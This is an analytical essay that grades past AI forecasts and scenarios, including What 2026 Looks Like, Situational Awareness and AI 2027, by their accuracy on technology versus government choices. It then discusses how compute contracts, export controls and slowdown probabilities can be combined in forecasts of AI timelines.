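Many of the forecasts that fell short were themselves extrapolations, so this record doesn't simply show that trends beat judgement, though it may suggest that forecasters should expect more progress than seems reasonable. Cotra used a measured rate and slowed it, the AI Digest respondents extended revenue growth of two- to threefold a year, and Todd averaged a fast trend with a slow one. In each case there was a sensible reason to expect growth to return to an older or more ordinary rate, but it didn't. LEAP's median of 3.4 hours differed from Todd's six because they extended different stretches of METR's history.

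The evidence that forecasters have been too cautious about AI progress comes from a short and unusual period. Forecasts from before the boom show no consistent bias towards caution. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts six milestones that a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts had predicted too early and six too late. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. Some recent forecasters also expected progress too soon. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

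The misses since 2022 are also correlated. Scores on MATH, FrontierMath, the Olympiad and LiveCodeBench Pro all rose because developers scaled up language models and then taught them to reason at length. A forecaster who didn't foresee that would miss all four questions, so the four misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If progress slows, a forecaster who has learned only to adjust upward for surprises will overestimate progress on every question at once.

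Forecasts of human-level AI are even harder to learn from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares surveys of AI researchers, whose median date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The paper leaves open whether the researchers were responding to evidence or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. LEAP's answers from spring 2026 don't settle the question. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, which are 24 and 21 years ahead. Each survey defined its target differently, and LEAP's dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Still, LEAP's median dates are no earlier than the 2023 survey's, despite three years of rapid progress.

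Cotra raises another reason why the record may make fast forecasts look better than they are. In January 2026 she forecast what AI would be able to do in five areas by the end of the year. For each area she chose an easier task that she thought was 80% likely and a harder one that she thought was 20% likely. In August she scored herself on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, so her forecasts were still too slow six years after Bio Anchors.

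Progress was uneven, though. AI was well ahead of Cotra's forecasts in mathematics, where several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, but roughly on schedule in video and in organising events. She had thought it 80% likely that an AI would plan a child's birthday party for about 20 guests from start to finish, but in August she could not find a documented case. No AI had come close to organising a wedding. Cotra notes that she picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. Every benchmark in these surveys also had to be easy to specify, because a forecasting question can't be resolved unless someone can mark the result.

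## Have AI scenarios been better on technology or on the choices of companies and governments?

Unlike a forecast of a single benchmark number, a scenario forecast, which is a dated story of how events will unfold, has to cover people's choices, because describing a future year means deciding what companies sell and what governments do about it. Three AI scenarios are now old enough to check. They did well on technology and on what companies would build and spend, but worse on governments and politics, though that second result rests on fewer claims, some of them hard to grade.

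### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a history of the next five years, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that account had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He based the outline on trends in model size, spending and algorithms, taken partly from Cotra's Bio Anchors report, and invented the rest. He expected real events to diverge from his story quickly.

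The table sorts his main claims into technology and choices.

| Claim | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Technology | Close: Grok-2 used about 3 × 10^25 |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Technology | Too low: more than a billion |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025 | Technology | Happened in 2022 |
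| By 2025, companies improve AI mainly by having it work longer before answering | Company choice | Right |
| The US and China fight over chips with export controls in 2024 | Government choice | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
| Companies build enough chip factories to ease the shortage in 2024 | Company choice | Wrong |
| Campaigns and governments use AI propaganda on a huge scale | Political choice | Far less than he expected |
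| By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda | Political choice | Wrong |

An aside about the campaigning before "Harris' election" in 2024 also seems to assume that Kamala Harris won.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and found 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. (The post gives totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) Claims about later years were less accurate, with 7 of the 16 about 2024 right and 5 wrong. After about an hour's work, the grader had the impression that the technical claims had held up better than those about society, but did not count the two groups separately.

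In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo discussed his mistakes and gave several explanations for the missing propaganda, none of which he fully trusted. His usual answer is that governments, companies and parties were slower to use the technology for bad purposes than he had feared, but he is no longer sure of that. The effect may also be large but hidden, since the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results.

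His explanation for the divided internet is more specific. In 2021 many technology companies leaned left and moderated political speech accordingly. He assumed this would continue with better AI and conservatives would respond by building their own systems. Instead, such moderation went out of fashion, some companies switched to supporting Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter.

Kokotajlo made this mistake by extrapolating a trend in the behaviour of a few large companies. A few decisions can break such a trend. He could not easily have predicted the purchase of Twitter, but he might have asked how long the companies would gain from taking sides.

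Asking about motives would also have helped Kokotajlo with some of his product forecasts. He expected companies to train AI agents on games such as Diplomacy, and to sell assistants that played video games with their users. Companies trained agents on programming, mathematics and web research instead. He now thinks he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business, because processing video is expensive and few customers would pay extra for a companion in *Minecraft*.

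His successes came from asking what AI companies would obviously try next with the technology they already had. A model that predicts text can be trained to chat, a model that chats can be trained to write notes to itself before answering, and several such models can check each other's work. Companies had the means and the commercial motive to take each step, and they did. He says he was lucky to get the years so nearly right.

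### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extrapolated growth in the compute used for the largest training runs and in algorithmic efficiency, each at half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year. Together they make effective compute grow tenfold a year, and from this he concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027. He then reasoned informally about how the United States and China would react as they came to understand this.

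Aschenbrenner's trends held, and both of his rates are close to those John Crox measured when he checked Bio Anchors in 2025. Some of that agreement was guaranteed because Aschenbrenner had fitted his rates to data from many of the same years. His investment forecast is better evidence because it concerned money that companies had not yet spent, and they have spent more than he expected.

One assessment of Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast went out of date within months. He extrapolated AI revenue to an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), an evaluation from March, counted this as behind schedule because the highest available figure was $60 billion. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had together passed $100 billion. But Aschenbrenner's forecast was for a single big technology company, and Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 gives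 revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, or $68 billion a year. His date was therefore right for the industry's combined revenue but too early for any one AI developer.

His forecasts of choices were less accurate. He expected the leading companies to stop publishing their algorithms. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, would then fade, and the United States would gain a lasting lead. The leading American companies did become secretive, but Chinese companies developed good methods of their own and published their models. A second evaluation, from mid-2026, put the best open models three to six months behind the leaders and listed his forecast about open models as his clearest mistake.

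That verdict still holds in late 2026, though less clearly. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) places it first among open models on one widely used index. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The mid-2026 evaluator promised to reopen the question if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row, so a nine-month gap would still leave the forecast wrong.

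Aschenbrenner also predicted that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, a deadline that has not passed. The closest event so far came in October 2026, when President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America ahead in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes a team of four that will coordinate the government's work on AI.

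The government also runs the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Aschenbrenner described the government taking charge of building AGI, which neither programme does. A generous grader in 2028 could still call either one the beginning of his project.

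Evaluators disagree about Aschenbrenner's predictions on China. *How did Leopold do?* concluded that competition had intensified as he predicted and that most of his details were right. Readers replied that China's government was not acting as if it were racing to AGI. It had discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help its own chipmaker, Huawei, and it seemed to be spending little on AI compared with the United States. The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about how much rivalry counts as an arms race, and Aschenbrenner gave no threshold.

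AI models did much of the work in both of these evaluations. Claude, Anthropic's model, produced the substantive analysis for *How did Leopold do?*, and Google's Gemini criticised it over two rounds. The mid-2026 evaluator relied heavily on Claude for research and drafting and knew the earlier evaluation, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. The first version of *How did Leopold do?* said too little about the rivalry with China, which is central to the essay, and its author added a section after a reader objected. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* tested an AI grader, OpenAI's o3-mini without web search, on Kokotajlo's claims. On a scale from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right), its marks differed from the human's by 0.75 on average. Today's models are far better, but a person still has to check which claims they choose to grade.

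### *AI 2027* and the pace multiplier

Kokotajlo wrote his second scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, and they published it in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, like the 2021 story, then discarded the finished draft and started again. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

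AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the story, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything. AI 2027 warned that its forecast was much less well grounded after 2026, and that events in 2027 could plausibly run about five times faster or slower. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they expected real events to happen later than in the story.

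To measure the lag, Lifland and Kokotajlo use a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If the scenario has AI reach a certain score six months after publication and real AI takes eight, the multiplier is 6/8, or 0.75. Dividing the scenario's time from publication to an event by the multiplier gives a forecast for that event. *AI 2027* ends its takeoff in December 2027, about 33 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, the takeoff would end after 33/0.65, or about 51 months, in mid-2029.

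The figure of 0.65 comes from their grading of the predictions for 2025, published in February 2026. Some of the results were:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

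The combined figure varies by up to 26 percentage points depending on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo had 15 numerical predictions, 7 of them about compute, which had grown mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred to average within each category first, so that compute counted only once, and this gave 58% to 66%. This is sensible because the scenario's dates depend mainly on how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute.

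One component, uplift (how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers), scored a misleadingly low 17%. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, Kokotajlo explained that the scenario's starting estimate of uplift was too high. He and his co-authors now think that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for April 2025. Uplift had therefore been growing at about the expected rate from a lower starting point.

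In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase reflects faster progress, especially in revenue. But they also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the big miss on SWE-Bench Verified, so the new estimate is not strictly comparable with the old one. They have published no new grading since, but later revenue figures are ahead of the story. In the story, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in all of 2026, whereas Anthropic took in about $33 billion by the end of September, judging by the growth rates in its filing.

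The scenario was about as accurate on companies' choices as on its numerical predictions. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can write code and speed up research, and the leading companies have done the same. The authors thought their section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate. Their clearest mistake about companies was making OpenBrain's lead too large. Real competitors have stayed within about two months of each other, which matters because a company that is far ahead has more room to slow down. One reader objected that nobody can say who leads, since each company is ahead at different things.

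AI 2027 also overestimated security. In the scenario, OpenBrain can protect its models against criminal gangs and dishonest employees by mid-2026. The scenario's writers doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached that level, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents.

### The Chinese push that has not come

The scenario's largest claim about a government is that in mid-2026 China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, commits fully to AI and begins to nationalise research. The companies have to share what they know, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. Almost half of China's AI compute is used by the collective, and more than 80% of new chips go to a special zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

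In August the authors said they had seen no sign of this and would probably have heard if it were happening. Events since then support that view. DeepSeek, the obvious model for DeepCent, was raising at least $12 billion in October with backing from the internet company Tencent, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Investors would be unlikely to put that much into a company about to be absorbed into a state collective. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes brutal competition between Chinese AI companies, and *China’s Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the state's method "managed pluralism".

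The closest parallel is a five-year plan for a national data-centre network, worth about $295 billion, which China was drafting in June 2026, the month when a reader of the scenario might have expected the push. Under the plan, 80% of the technology would be made in China. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as squeezing out American chipmakers. The plan is a large state commitment to compute, but it does not merge the companies.

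The numbers in the same part of AI 2027 were much closer to reality. In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The AI 2027 team cited a gap of about four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which it suspects is too small, and Ahmed's figure is up to nine months. The team also still thinks its estimate that China has 12% of the world's AI compute is reasonable. The scenario was roughly right about China's position but wrong about how its government would respond.

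Many people might have made the same mistake. In the *Intelligence Rising* games, the players of China's government and its leading company usually acted as one team. *AI 2027* does not report which of its parts came from tabletop exercises, so readers can't tell whether the Chinese push came from those games or from the authors' own reasoning.

### The State of AI Report's forecasts

Three scenarios by two lead authors are a small sample. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, offers a longer record. Each edition since 2018 has included predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. With half credit for partial hits, the score is 57%.

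State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists every forecast with a topic label, a verdict and a reason, so readers can compare the verdicts across topics.

| Topic | Forecasts | Hits | Partial | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
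| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Others | 14 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 57% |

The labels are a poor guide to which forecasts are about technology and which are about choices. The forecast that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training one model counts as research, although it concerns a spending decision, and most of the hardware forecasts are about mergers, market values and trade policy. Policy and industry forecasts together score 67%, slightly better than research forecasts, but this is weak evidence that choices are no harder to forecast than technology.

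The twenty forecasts that depend on a technical result, such as an AI beating a professional at *StarCraft II*, scored 68%, with twelve hits, three partial hits and five misses. The twelve that depend on a government, regulator, court or electorate scored 42%, with two hits, six partial hits and four misses. One of those two hits was a prediction of "limited progress" on global AI governance, which is close to a forecast of no change.

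Both groups of predictions are small, and someone else would sort a few cases differently. For example, regulators opposed Nvidia's failed attempt to buy the chip designer Arm, and counting that case under governments would add a third correct prediction there. The publishers also grade their own predictions and deliberately choose unusual events, so the percentages are weak evidence of how predictable governments are in general. They do suggest that these forecasters found governments harder to predict than laboratories.

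Several of the wrong predictions were too early. The 2018 edition predicted that access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It did not, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Kokotajlo predicted the controls too late, placing them in 2024. Both correctly predicted that the two countries would fight over chips but got the timing of the American government's actions wrong.

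### Why choices are harder to grade

Some of the difference in accuracy between technology and choices may come from the grading. All 15 predictions behind the 65% figure were numerical. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the rest of the story themselves, with remarks such as "seems correct". Any estimate of how well the story predicted decisions has to start from those remarks.

Vague claims can be impossible to grade. In *AI 2027*, the US Department of Defense "quietly but significantly" expands its direct contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026. An outsider could not easily show that this hadn't happened, because the scenario gives no minimum amount and the contracts might stay secret. The claim that DeepCent's collective would control almost half of China's AI compute has a number and a date, so it could clearly turn out wrong. A scorecard that includes only checkable claims therefore penalises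 authors for being specific. Predictions about technology can be vague too. One of the State of AI Report's forecasts for 2027 is just "AGI 2027", with no definition.

Claims about choices also tend to fail together. The shared research, the collective, the special zone and the allocation of chips all follow from one decision by China's leader, so counting them separately turns one miss into four. The propaganda and the divided internet in the 2021 story are similarly linked. Benchmark scores are linked too, but a scenario usually has many technical trends to check and only two or three major political turns.

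A fair test would also compare the scenarios with a no-change forecast, which no published grading does. The scenarios would easily have won on technology, but the result for governments is mixed. The no-change forecast would have done better on Chinese nationalisation and the divided internet, and so far on an American AGI project. It would have missed the export controls, which Kokotajlo predicted. That one success matters a good deal, because there are so few cases and the controls were the most consequential government decision about AI in the period.

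Finally, the people whose choices a scenario describes may read it. In May 2025 Vance told an interviewer that he had read *AI 2027*, and he now sits on the Super Intelligence Force. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, says he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, and it has also published proposals for regulating AI. There is no evidence that the scenario caused any government decision. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors want governments to avoid parts of the future they described, so, like Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons, the scenario could turn out wrong because officials heeded it. This is less of a problem for benchmark trends. Developers may train harder for a test because somebody predicted a high score, but they can't raise the score just by deciding to.

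## How can trends and decision-makers be combined in a forecast of AI timelines?

A scenario combines trends and decisions in a single story, so readers can't tell how much of a predicted date comes from growth rates and how much from the writer's view of governments. Four other methods make these influences easier to distinguish. A forecaster can predict each driver of progress by the method that suits it, make the trend forecast conditional on a decision, adjust the trend when she has strong evidence about a decision, or average separate forecasts.

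### Algorithms from the trend, compute from the contracts

A forecaster can extrapolate the algorithmic part of effective compute, because thousands of researchers contribute to it and no single decision controls it. A few companies control the other part, physical compute, through orders, leases and loans, many of which are public. An older model from Epoch AI already treated algorithmic progress, investment and the supply of compute separately, but it extrapolated each from its past values. A forecaster can keep that structure and replace the investment trend with what companies have agreed to buy.

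Anthropic is the easiest developer to examine this way because it listed its obligations when it filed to go public. If its compute spending, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, keeps growing at the fourfold annual rate that Epoch AI measured, it will total roughly $102 billion in the 12 months from October 2026.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the company's obligations, most of them for computing, fall due in those 12 months. If Anthropic spent only that much, its spending would grow about 2.4-fold a year. To stay on trend, it would have to spend about $30 billion more on compute within the year.

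The gap between the trend and the contracted rate has a modest effect on an AI timeline. Suppose compute grows in line with spending, and algorithmic efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, the rate John Crox found when he checked Bio Anchors in 2025. If the trend continued, Anthropic's effective compute would grow 12-fold a year and reach a thousand times today's level in 2.8 years. At the contracted rate, it would grow 7.2-fold a year and take 3.5 years, about nine months longer.

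Contracts are much less informative about later years. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of obligations are due before the end of 2030. After the first 12 months, these average about $117 billion a year, a rate the spending trend would pass in mid-2027. But a company has little reason to sign in 2026 for everything it will need in 2030. Anyone who treats existing contracts as a complete forecast will predict a slowdown every year, much as the International Energy Agency did for solar power.

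Knowing how Anthropic makes decisions helps in interpreting its compute contracts. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. He said it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. If it still plans this way, it probably expects to need more compute than it has signed for, so the contracts are better treated as a low estimate than a central one.

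The commitments are not a guaranteed minimum, though. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, about a quarter of an earlier total, carried conditions or termination rights. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time while the company's bills are fixed. Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million mainly on compute it had bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under multi-year deals. Some of the missing $30 billion would probably be short-notice compute.

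### Construction and credit

Large projects take time to build, so a forecaster can often predict when new capacity will arrive. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the funding for a $50 billion plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, released in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. They expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres.

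Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced the plan, so the lenders were relying on its growth. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips go into use, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not back pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

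Lenders' decisions still matter, and they may matter more each year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to draw on savings, borrow, or slow their spending. A forecaster could watch interest rates on debt like Anthropic's, because a sharp rise would probably come months before any fall in chip deliveries.

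Reasoning about investors and builders can also predict a slowdown too early. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to a project and cautious investors would want to see returns before paying for the next step. By June 2026 the record for computing capacity in a single data centre was still doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The 2.5-fold annual growth in newly sold computing power has shown hints of slowing, but Epoch AI found in October that these were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The predicted slowdown may still come, but so far extrapolating the trend has been more accurate.

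### A rule on renting chips

A company's budget does not show how export controls limit its compute. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using chips remotely to get round limits on shipments.

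Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. The guide also says that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and that exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now require a licence unless the buyer is American.

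Suppose a Chinese developer rents half its compute from foreign data centres and loses all of it. If its compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the loss sets its compute back nine months. If its algorithms also improve threefold a year, the loss sets its effective compute back about four months. The nine-month figure is the right one for forecasting the developer's compute, while the four-month figure is closer to the effect on what its AI can do.

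Even the four-month estimate may be too low, because better algorithms depend partly on compute. Researchers find them by running experiments, so a developer that loses half its chips will probably also improve its algorithms more slowly. Likewise, a developer with more compute than expected can run more experiments. The main weakness of forecasting the drivers separately is that it leaves out this dependence.

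A published rule may also never take effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it. The public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, and the government may still change it.

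### The AI Futures Model

A forecaster can state which decisions her forecast assumes instead of predicting them. The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project maintain, does this. It predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones, beginning with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model calculates how fast effective compute will grow, allowing for AI's contribution to research. The forecast also depends on how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, which nobody can measure directly.

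AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the first version, which estimated this requirement from METR's time horizons. AI Futures Project later came to see this as a weak foundation. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon is long enough. People also disagree about whether the trend is faster than exponential, and the answer greatly changes the forecast date. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added two other ways of estimating the requirement, which they call anchors.

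Their preferred anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling of uplift minus 1 every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how this time changes when one of his inputs changes.

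| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |

The date barely depends on the threshold. This is an improvement on time horizons, where the choice of threshold moved the forecast by more than two years. But the date depends heavily on today's uplift, and the evidence for that is poor. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026, staff estimated an uplift of 4 on average, but they may overestimate how much AI helps them.

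The third anchor is revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so the forecasters extend that relation and guess how much revenue a company would earn when it first has an Automated Coder. They expected revenue growth to slow, and used five- to sevenfold a year as their median for the current rate. Anthropic's 47% growth in the following quarter equals about 4.6-fold a year, slightly below that range. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million that quarter, and scarce compute may also have limited sales, so revenue depends on more than the models' ability.

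Each author weights the three anchors, and the model blends the results. Halstead's version gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowers to 60% to allow for things the model leaves out.

### Adding the slowdown back

All of these forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before August 2026, the forecasters' documentation implied that they had allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of them were assuming there would be none. They decided that forecasting the fastest feasible case is more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown is.

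The choice separates a technical question from a political one, but somebody making plans still needs the overall probability. She can calculate it from three numbers:

overall chance = (1 − s) × F + s × D,

where s is the chance of a slowdown, F is the forecast without one and D is the forecast with one. Suppose the trend gives a 40% chance of some AI milestone by the end of 2028 and 65% by the end of 2030, and that a slowdown would cut these to 5% and 30%.

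| Chance of a slowdown | Milestone by end of 2028 | Milestone by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 65% |
| 20% | 33% | 58% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 30% |

Each 10-point increase in the probability of a slowdown lowers the forecast by 3.5 points. Two people who agree about the technology but disagree about politics, one putting a slowdown at 20% and the other at 50%, will therefore have forecasts 10.5 points apart. By the same method, someone who thinks a slowdown is 20% likely, and that it would halve the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, should lower Halstead's 60% to 54%.

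The condition needs to be something observers can check. Nobody will be able to tell in 2030 whether progress was as fast as technically feasible, because companies make cautious or mistaken choices even without government interference. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. If an Automated Coder hasn't arrived by then, forecasters could say that the condition had failed. A condition such as "no law or treaty limits the training compute of American developers before 2030" would be easier to score, although it would rule out fewer kinds of slowdown.

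### How likely is a slowdown?

Published probabilities of a pause or of binding limits on AI development are scarce, and AI Futures chose not to give one. A forecaster can get a crude starting point from the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events with little history. If something has not happened in t years, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next n years at n/(t + n + 1).

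No national government seems to have capped the training compute of its own leading developers in the four years since ChatGPT came out. The rule therefore gives a 29% chance of a cap by the end of 2028 and 44% by the end of 2030. With the figures from the table, the overall chance of the milestone would be 30% by 2028 and 49% by 2030. These overall chances are probably too low, because a slowdown that starts in late 2030 can hardly affect whether the milestone is reached by the end of that year.

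The rule is also very sensitive to the starting year. Counting from 1956, when researchers began to use the term "artificial intelligence", gives only 5% by 2030. For most of that time there was nothing a government would have wanted to limit, so the later starting point is more reasonable, but it leaves only four years of history to count.

Recent events offer evidence both for and against regulation slowing AI development. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that California nonprofits had sued five groups of developers, seeking to bar them from developing or deploying more capable systems. The AI Futures team is also campaigning for limits. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on the team's essay recommending an international deal with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The American government has meanwhile restricted China's access to chips, with the stated aim of keeping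 the United States in the lead. That is binding regulation of compute, but it doesn't slow American developers and may encourage them to go faster. An estimate of the chance of "binding regulation" is therefore useful only if its author specifies whom the regulation binds and what it limits.

### Fast progress may provoke a slowdown

The formula assumes the chance of a slowdown doesn't depend on the speed of progress. But governments are more likely to intervene if AI is advancing quickly and causing alarm, so the formula overstates the chance of early dates.

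Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without a slowdown, the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 is 70% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, which averages 40% as before. A slowdown cuts each chance to an eighth, as it cut 40% to 5%. Suppose also that governments impose a slowdown with a probability of 35% if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. The average probability of a slowdown is still 20%, but the overall chance of the milestone is 29% instead of 33%, because slowdowns happen mostly when progress is fast, which is when the milestone would otherwise be more likely.

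This also changes the meaning of a conditional forecast. In the example, if someone reports from 2028 that governments never intervened, the chance that AI reached the milestone is only 34%, because the absence of a slowdown is a sign that progress was slow. The trend's 40% is the chance of reaching the milestone if something ruled out a slowdown in every case. A prediction market on "AI by 2028 if no slowdown" would estimate the first probability, whereas AI Futures is forecasting the second.

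Fast progress could also lead a government that fears losing a race to give its developers money and power, which would bring the milestone forward. Officials might also react too late. If CFG's scenario builders are right that governments will wait until AI has greatly accelerated AI research, a company might already have an Automated Coder by then. A forecaster should therefore estimate both whether a slowdown would happen and when it would start.

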